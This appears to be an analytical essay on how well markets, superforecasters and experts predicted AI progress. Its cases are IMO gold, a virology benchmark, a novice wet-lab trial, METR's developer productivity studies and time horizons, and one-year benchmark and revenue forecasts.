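| Kalshi | Before 1 January 2026 | None stated | Not stated | IMO Grand Challenge Committee and XTX Markets |
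| Polymarket | 31 December 2025 | None stated | Not stated | IMO Grand Challenge or AIMO |

The last column turned out to matter most. The IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal by researchers for a fair test of AI at the Olympiad, and the AIMO, a prize competition backed by the trading firm XTX Markets, are both separate from the Olympiad itself. The Grand Challenge requires developers to make the AI open-source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky had noticed this in 2021 and called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle", so he restated his forecast as one about technical capability. Neither Kalshi's nor Polymarket's rules mentioned open source, but both relied on an organisation that required it.

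Even two thoughtful bettors, Yudkowsky and Christiano, left the terms of their bet unclear. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano had in mind an AI built before the July contest. In early 2025, traders on Manifold argued over whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems, and one bought 10,000 units of "No" during the argument. Christiano then said he would judge the bet by the 2025 contest only.

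Christiano later wrote out his conditions. He allowed no partial credit, and a company couldn't run a hundred systems and report only the one that succeeded. If people translated a problem into a formal language, their translation couldn't make it easier or contain the answer. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and would give the company the benefit of the doubt about last-minute adjustments if it made its attempt within a week of the contest. He would have raised his forecast from 8% to 10% if companies had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems, so the ambiguity that traders fought over changed his estimate by about two percentage points.

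### Thirty per cent and seventy per cent

In the spring of 2025, a Manifold user pointed out that real-money markets stood at about 30% while Manifold's 2025-only market stood at 70%. Kalshi's "Yes" contract cost 30 cents at around that time. Another user suggested that the real-money contracts were probably about an open-source AI, which could explain the gap.

Some rough arithmetic supports this explanation. Users forecasting in Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) gave a 17% chance that someone would win the AIMO's main prize in 2025. (Their probabilities for the different years added up to 109%, so 17% may be a little high.) If the chance of an AI reaching gold level was 70%, as on Manifold, and nobody could win the prize without reaching it, there was a 53% chance of a gold-level score without the prize. If q is the chance that a real-money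 site would pay out in that case, the contract was worth 17% + 53% × q. A price of 30% implies that q was about one in four. The two groups of traders could therefore have agreed about the technology and still produced prices 40 points apart.

Real-money traders may also have been more sceptical about AI than Manifold's users. The prices alone can't separate the two explanations, but the outcomes help. OpenAI and Google announced gold-level scores in July, yet the last trades on Polymarket's 2025 contract priced "Yes" at a tenth of a cent. Its 929 traders had traded about $1 million by then, far more than the $88,000 on Kalshi, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the price. The traders evidently expected neither of the named organisations to declare a winner, but Google's result met the conditions of both Manifold markets in the table.

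The real-money price of 30% on a contract that resolved "No" and the play-money price of 70% on one that resolved "Yes" both have a Brier score of 0.09. Someone who scored both prices against the headline "AI wins gold" would give the real-money price 0.49 and wrongly conclude that the play-money price was more accurate.

Manifold's own contracts show the same effect, though they all use the same currency. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved "No" on 29 July because the gold-level models were not available to outsiders before the contest. A similar Manifold market, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, traded at 6%. After the contest, Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reached gold level on the 2025 problems by having models repeatedly check and correct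 their own proofs. These models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been public before the contest. Whether a "publicly accessible AI" could win gold therefore depended on whether the procedure counted as part of the AI.

Metaculus separated these questions more clearly. Its users' median date for a gold medal was January 2026 for a publicly available language model and June 2026 for an open-source AI. The earlier forecasts in Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* put the open-source date in July 2026, with the middle half of the distribution between March 2025 and October 2028. The dates from 2021 to 2024 that Mowshowitz quotes probably come from the same question, although his title for it omits "open-source". If so, the 2024 median looks late partly because the question was stricter.

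### A contract on something that had already happened

In November 2025, Polymarket opened a contract on whether an AI would win a gold medal in 2026, with the same two organisations as judges. Two companies had already reached gold level, so a contract that depended only on ability should have traded close to 100 cents. It cost 78 cents in late April, according to Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, and 82 cents at another point before the contest.

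In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced that their models had scored full marks, as reported in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). Olympiad graders had verified the scores. The price of "Yes" on Polymarket then fell to between 15% and 22%, even though traders had become more confident that AI could do the mathematics. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* attributes the fall to doubts about whether the scores satisfied the market's rules, since only school pupils can enter the contest and receive medals, and no AI had officially taken part.

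The earlier prices of around 80% are harder to defend, because the 2025 contract had the same wording and had ended near zero despite two gold-level scores. But few people were watching the market. Orrery counted $2,600 in outstanding orders in April and $1.82 of trading in a day, so a trader who spotted the problem could gain little by correcting it.

### Comparing forecasts made at the same time

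The table scores the main forecasts on whether any AI would reach gold level by the 2025 contest. It treats Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" as 16%. It also treats Burnham's 70% for AlphaProof as a forecast for any AI, which favors him because a language model reached gold level rather than AlphaProof.

| Forecast | Made in | Probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 | 2.53 |
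| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | 16% | 0.71 | 1.83 |
| Manifold, on the bet | early 2022 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| XPT domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Manifold, on the bet | early 2025 | 82% | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Burnham | July 2025 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Manifold, on the bet | just before OpenAI's announcement | 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |

Manifold's 82% looks far better than the XPT's 2.3%, but its traders had two and a half more years of evidence, including AI's silver-level score in 2024. That evidence can explain much of the gap. Suppose the silver-level score was 80% likely if AI was going to win gold in 2025, and 10% likely if it wasn't. The score then multiplies the odds of gold by eight. An XPT expert who started at 8.6% should have moved to 43%, about where Manifold stood just before the contest. A superforecaster who started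 at 2.3% should have reached only 16%, so the later evidence can't explain all of that miss. The 43% and 16% depend on the assumed likelihoods, but any sensible choice would raise both forecasts substantially.

A fairer test compares forecasts made at the same time. In 2022 the market did much better than everyone else in the table, with a price of 40% against forecasts of 16% or less. But the price was at 40% because one trader had stopped betting "No" there, so it hardly reflected the considered judgement of a crowd. The trader still thought the price too high but didn't want to tie up money until 2025. This reluctance keeps prices on distant, unlikely events too high, and here it happened to push the price towards the right answer.

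In July 2025, by contrast, Burnham's forecast was more accurate than the market's. He had studied the problems and the systems closely, and he gave 70% when the market gave 40–45%. His advantage is smaller if the forecast is also judged on the kind of system he named, which was wrong. Still, these comparisons don't suggest that trading itself made the forecasts more accurate, since Metaculus users, who don't trade, had also brought their date forward by 17 years between 2021 and 2024.

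Manifold's price was less accurate just before OpenAI's announcement than it had been in early 2025, because traders spent the spring learning about public models while the models that won gold were still private. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's result, said it surprised even many of the company's own researchers.

Christiano thought his forecast looked too low mainly because public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He thought bias had also pushed the number down, because people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field and because he had wanted his final number to be consistent with what he had said at first.

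The choice of problems also helped the AI systems. More than 15% of the students solved problem 3, the highest share for any problem 3 in at least ten years, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. If problem 3 had been as hard as usual, both companies' systems might have solved only four problems and scored 28 points. It is unclear whether that would have won gold, because the threshold also falls when the problems are harder. In 2026, 28 points would have been one short of the gold threshold.

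## A virology test and two controlled trials

Benchmarks and Olympiad scores measure what an AI system can do by itself. Forecasters have also predicted how much AI systems would help people, and in biology we can compare the two kinds of forecast. In the winter of 2024–25, biologists and superforecasters estimated when AI would match expert virologists on a written test. Later in 2025, a similar group predicted how well beginners would do in a real laboratory with AI's help. The first group expected AI to match the virologists years later than it did, and the second expected the beginners to do far better than they did. Economists and machine-learning researchers also overestimated how much AI would speed up experienced programmers.

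### A milestone expected after 2030

The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test cover practical problems in virus research, such as how to fix an experiment that has gone wrong, and exclude explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. According to TIME, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Most respondents expected the milestone after 2030. The institute reported in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

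A median date doesn't show how likely a forecaster thought the milestone was in the next few months. Someone who thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive in any month, with a median five years away, gives it about a 3% chance of arriving within three months. Forecasters who expected slow progress at first would have given it a lower chance. The result was therefore a large surprise, though it is only one case.

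Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, was already testing AI systems on these questions. TIME reports that the forecasters didn't know this. Like the early forecasters of AlphaGo's success, they may have been predicting something that had nearly happened or had already happened.

They apparently didn't know how well the virologists would do, either. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, reports that the comparison with human experts came after the survey. The questions turned out to be very hard for people. Experts answered only 21.1% correctly on the part of the test without images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. Teams presumably did better, but a respondent who expected virologists to get most answers right was imagining a much stronger AI system than the milestone required.

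The superforecasters knew less about biology than the biologists did and more about forecasting, but they also expected to wait until about 2030. The biologists' unfamiliarity with AI is therefore probably not the main reason their forecast was wrong.

### A hypothetical answer about risk

The institute also asked experts for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had matched the top team of virologists. TIME combined this forecast with o3's result and said in a headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

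However, the experts gave the 1.5% in answer to a hypothetical question, before they knew the result, so it was not a judgment about o3. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the same people again, but it doesn't appear to have published any new answers, so we don't know how far they changed their minds.

The nearest substitute is another survey by the institute, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. It took place months after o3's result became public. The 77 respondents were again biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, but the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%. The panel was different, and some respondents may not have heard about o3, but if people in this field had raised their forecasts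 to the level that the hypothetical answers implied, the median should have been closer to 1.5%.

Forecasters can have good reasons for not following their own hypothetical answers. The question's premise was that AI would pass the test in early 2026. Someone who gave both 0.3% and 1.5% can't have thought this more than 20% likely, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3%. They were imagining a world in which AI had advanced unusually fast in every respect. When a model does pass the test early, forecasters can reasonably conclude that AI is more dangerous than they thought, but also that the test was easier than it looked.

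The experts seem to have treated the test as nearly equivalent to a practical ability. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.5% if AI scored well on the written exam and 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The difference is too small to mean much in a sample of 46, but one would expect the second estimate to be clearly higher, because making a live virus is far closer to a real danger than a good exam score is.

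The sample may also overrepresent experts who worry about the subject, since they may be more willing to volunteer their time. The institute invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and about 3% finished, according to the forum post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the practical effect directly. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, which had matched the virologists. They had the models' safety filters switched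 off.

Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to find out which materials they needed. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus used in research. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

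Some of the other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, but a modest benefit is still the most plausible reading.

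The participants' records suggest why o3's test score didn't translate into finished work. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and beginners couldn't tell they were wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show the hand movements. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

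Getting answers out of the models was probably not the main obstacle. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, gave non-experts biology tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. Those who used AI models consistently beat a group limited to internet search, and they outscored trained experts on several benchmarks.

As the weeks went by, the laboratory participants using AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

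### Predictions for the laboratory trial

Active Site, the nonprofit that ran this trial, didn't approach the Forecasting Research Institute until August 2025, when the eight weeks were nearly over. The 77 forecasters still answered before the results were known, which is enough for a fair test. The table also includes the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

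| Forecast or result | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, though they warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

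The ranking also depends on what one scores. The virologists were far too optimistic about beginners in general, perhaps because they had forgotten what it's like to learn the work without a teacher. But their medians imply that AI would make success only 1.3 times as likely, the closest of any group to the later pooled estimate of 1.4. The superforecasters were better at judging the difficulty of the work, and no better at judging how much AI would help. (Dividing one median by another is a crude way to get a group's view of the effect, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

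Bad luck can't explain the gap between the forecast and the result for the AI group. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.4%. The forecast for the internet group was less clearly wrong, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

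The predicted doubling is harder to rule out. The main comparison included only nine successes, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.3. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. So forecasters certainly underestimated how hard the work was and probably overestimated AI's contribution, but the trial was too small to measure the second error precisely.

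Three months later the institute told the forecasters the results and asked again, and 65 replied. On the risk of an outbreak, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them, which moved the median from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their forecasts for beginners changed much more. These respondents had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed with 2025 models. They now expected 7% to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models.

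That may be an overcorrection. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, but the middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. After being surprised in 2022, the Hypermind crowd also expected too little further change on MMLU.

### Programmers who expected to be faster

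METR, a group that evaluates what AI systems can do, ran the other trial. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the typical project had more than a million lines of code.

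Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for each job. Listing the jobs beforehand matters because AI can inflate other measures of output, for instance by producing longer code that does the same thing. The programmers completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each, between February and June 2025. For most of the AI-assisted work, they used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

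For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the 34 economists forecast 61 minutes with AI, the 54 machine-learning experts forecast 62, and the programmers themselves forecast 76. All three groups predicted a speedup, but the job took 119 minutes with AI, a slowdown of 19% (95% interval 2% to 39%).

The experts had detailed information about the study's design, the projects and the programmers' experience with AI. Becker and colleagues also paid them for accuracy, up to $50 or in some cases $100. The payment rule wasn't strictly proper, because no payment could fall below zero, but it's hard to see how that would have led everyone to forecast a large speed-up.

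A more likely cause is that the experts relied on earlier experiments. Becker and colleagues cite two that found speed-ups of 21% and 56% on artificial programming tasks, and others in which programmers with AI produced 14% to 51% more output. The average of the first two figures is 38.5%, midway between the two expert groups' forecasts. That may be a coincidence, but anyone who used published results as a base rate would have forecast something close to it. Those results were a poor base rate for this trial. In the experiment that found 56%, programmers wrote a very basic web server from scratch, which has little in common with repairing a huge program they already know well.

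If the economists and machine-learning experts were reading the same few studies, their near-perfect agreement was closer to a single opinion than to independent confirmation from two fields.

The programmers' own forecast was the least wrong, perhaps because they knew their projects. They were also fairly good at predicting which jobs would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But after months of work they still believed that AI had made their jobs 20% shorter. A programmer does each job only once, either with AI or without it, and so can't see how long it would have taken the other way.

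Screen recordings showed that programmers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the programmers' familiarity with their code, the size of the projects and the AI's unreliability all contributed to the slowdown. They warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal.

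### What the 2026 follow-up changed

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It included 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues reported that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the returning programmers, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new recruits, AI shortened tasks by 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

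METR doesn't trust these numbers, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some jobs because they might have to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The jobs that would have benefited most from AI were therefore missing, so the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimates. METR calls the data "very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up.

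The 2025 trial had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting tasks, and large, open-ended ones where AI might have helped more. The participant also thought people would be wrong to cite the result three months later.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much the missing jobs affect the result. METR's data imply an overall speed-up of about 6%. The figure rises to 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect among the missing jobs and programmers.

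The original forecasts were still wrong, because they were about the tools of early 2025. But the programmers' predicted saving of 24% is well within the interval for the returning participants less than a year later, and the experts' predictions of 38% and 39% are at its edge or just beyond. The forecasters may have been right about where the technology was heading but expected it too soon. The same could turn out to be true of the laboratory forecasts, since Hong and colleagues tested models that are now well over a year old.

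Faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster organisation. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers. Their individual gains persisted into May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per programmer grew several times faster than the gains. Surveys can't easily settle the matter either. METR (2026) ran one in May and cautions that respondents struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately, as the programmers in its first trial had already shown.

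### Too low on scores, too high on effects

A test milestone is reached as soon as any system achieves it, but a practical effect is an average over many people, most of whom don't use the model especially well. It also depends on every part of the job. Suppose a two-hour programming job includes 40 minutes of writing code, and a tool that is excellent at writing code halves that time, saving 20 minutes. If the programmer spends another 40 minutes writing prompts, waiting and making corrections, the job takes 17% longer.

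Participants in the laboratory trial had to succeed at three tasks. If AI made beginners 25% more likely to succeed at growing cells, roughly as it did in the trial, and had no effect on the other two tasks, the share finishing all three would rise from 6.6% to only about 8%. Forecasters who considered the most impressive thing a model could do, rather than the step where most beginners got stuck, would have expected a much larger increase.

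A single mistaken belief could produce both errors in biology. Someone who assumes that a system needs a working virologist's skill to pass a virologists' test will expect passing to take many years, because that skill is hard to acquire. After learning that a model has passed, the same person will expect it to help a beginner as much as a virologist working beside them would. The experts gave similar risk estimates for the exam and for the practical ability, which fits this explanation. It remains a conjecture, because the institute surveyed different panels about the test and the trial, and nobody has published a comparison of individual forecasters' answers to both.

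Part of the overestimate may have nothing to do with AI. Hong and colleagues point to research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments too. The XPT's participants likewise expected too much from hydrogen and carbon capture. (One-year forecasts of the risk levels that AI companies would assign to their own models also missed, but those levels partly reflect company policy.)

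AI's practical effects can also exceed expectations. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

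These were a few people's expectations, not an aggregated forecast. The estimate is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falling to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The measure is partly a test score, because METR judged Anthropic's pace largely by how quickly its models improved on tasks with clear answers. The surprise is therefore only partial evidence that forecasters have begun to underestimate practical effects as well. Anthropic's researchers also differ from the people in the two trials in ways that favour AI. They are experts who can spot a wrong answer, they do nearly all their work on computers, and they can use models that the company hasn't released.

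## One-year forecasts of AI progress for 2025 and 2026

Predicting next year's score on a test that AI systems already take should be much easier than predicting a gold medal four years ahead. In late 2024 the website AI Digest opened a survey in which anyone could forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, the revenue of three leading AI companies, the risk levels that OpenAI would assign to its models, and how many Americans would see technology as the country's main problem.

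### Close on benchmarks, far off on revenue

Most of the 421 respondents found the survey through AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter. Epoch AI analyzed the results and described the group as fairly junior. 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, seventeen years earlier than the pooled forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

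The crowd's forecast was the median of everyone's individual median, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. (The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, helped to run the survey.)

| Question | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
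| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. Two of the starting values changed because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

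The nearly exact FrontierMath forecast combined two groups who missed in opposite directions. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among the 138 people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among the 275 who answered afterwards. The later group also saw a starting value that was high by the standard used to settle the question. OpenAI had measured o3's 24% itself, but AI Digest used Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

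Some of the results are also uncertain. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and newer, untested models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the test the forecasters considered was not quite the same as the one the best models took.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the result, and fewer than half did. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, but on revenue only 58% did. The benchmark figures show good calibration for a crowd of volunteers, and far better calibration than the Hypermind crowd's on MATH in 2022.

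### Why Cybench came in high and SWE-bench low

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. On Cybench, a hacking test, several said the tasks were hard but didn't extrapolate from the trend in scores. Many also lowered their forecasts of what AI could do because they expected companies to withhold high scores, which might bring unwelcome scrutiny. But Anthropic did report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company was able to set up.

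On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected companies to train hard for a test they like to advertise, and thought benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores start climbing. Both arguments were reasonable. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so a score near 88% was within reach, and it couldn't explain why no single model achieved one. Some respondents had even started from the outdated 55%, which should have made the forecast too low.

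The crowd predicted a gain of about 1.1 in log-odds on both Cybench and SWE-bench, with the SWE-bench gain measured from o3's score. The actual gains were 2.1 on Cybench and 0.5 on SWE-bench. The crowd had a fair idea of how much scores on a typical benchmark rise in a year, but its reasons for treating these two differently didn't improve its forecasts.

### An outdated baseline

The revenue forecast was off by a factor of 1.9. AI Digest had asked for annualized revenue, meaning December's revenue times twelve. Some respondents may have given the total for the year instead, but of the 33 who explained their reasoning, only two clearly meant the yearly total, while nine clearly meant annualized revenue.

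The outdated starting figure had a larger effect. The $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the correct figure for December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw, and the same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for nearly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold, faster than almost anyone expected. Respondents who wrote down a growth rate mostly expected revenue to double or triple.

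Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she predicted about $17 billion. She had misread the question as asking for the yearly total. She concluded that this hadn't mattered, because she had just multiplied the figure she was shown.

### Public concern and OpenAI's risk levels

The crowd expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's main problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about half. People who forecast more than 5% tended to expect lost jobs and worries about AI safety to catch the public's attention. Most of the others probably didn't think hard about the difference between 1% and 2%, and chose a round number that seemed small. Respondents who spend the day reading about AI may also overestimate how much other people think about it.

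The median forecasts were 60% that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category. Respondents had doubted that models would give beginners meaningful help with CBRN weapons. Epoch AI counts this as an error, though the laboratory trial with beginners makes that less certain.

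### A forecast for December, nearly reached in May

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about a different measure, METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has each AI model attempt every task six times and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the success rate on the curve falls to 80%.

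LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked panelists to forecast the best 80% horizon by the end of the year. The best was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts'.

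Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's old estimate of the doubling time. The panelists' medians therefore fit the old trend, though the panelists may not have had it in mind. But *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from early 2026, had already calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, 1.5 hours would become about 7.5 by the end of December.

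Their longer forecasts don't fit any recent trend. The median expert expected AI to complete 8-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the public by 2037. Going from the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours in December 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of about three years. Experts may have expected some obstacle, or answered the two questions without checking one against the other.

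The same survey updated LEAP's dates for artificial general intelligence, defined as an affordable commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

An earlier LEAP survey shows that a short lead time doesn't make a forecast reliable without a usable trend. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But that score came from only 15 problems. A reader pointed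 out that the four best earlier models had solved one each, so the forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems and the result was five. Those four scores were identical, so they gave forecasters no growth rate to extrapolate.

### The latest time horizons

METR has since had to rebuild its test. By May, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test set had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new METR measurements, based on much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish still doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI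 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

The working-week figure is presumably a 50% horizon, so it doesn't directly answer LEAP's question about the 80% horizon. Naam's critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from general capability scores with AI's record on real work inside two companies. His ratios imply an extrapolated 80% horizon of roughly six to nine hours. If that is right, LEAP's forecasts for December were too low by about half, and the milestone that experts expected in 2030 is close or has already been reached.

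Naam argues that these horizons are a poor guide to real work. He estimates that AI reaches 80% success on the companies' internal tasks only for those that take a human up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's working day. Its November tests included work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

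Even so, progress on real work has been fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Since the October rate on the longer tasks was higher than the March rate on tasks half as long, the length of task the agents could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success, so the pace of progress depends on how reliable the work has to be.

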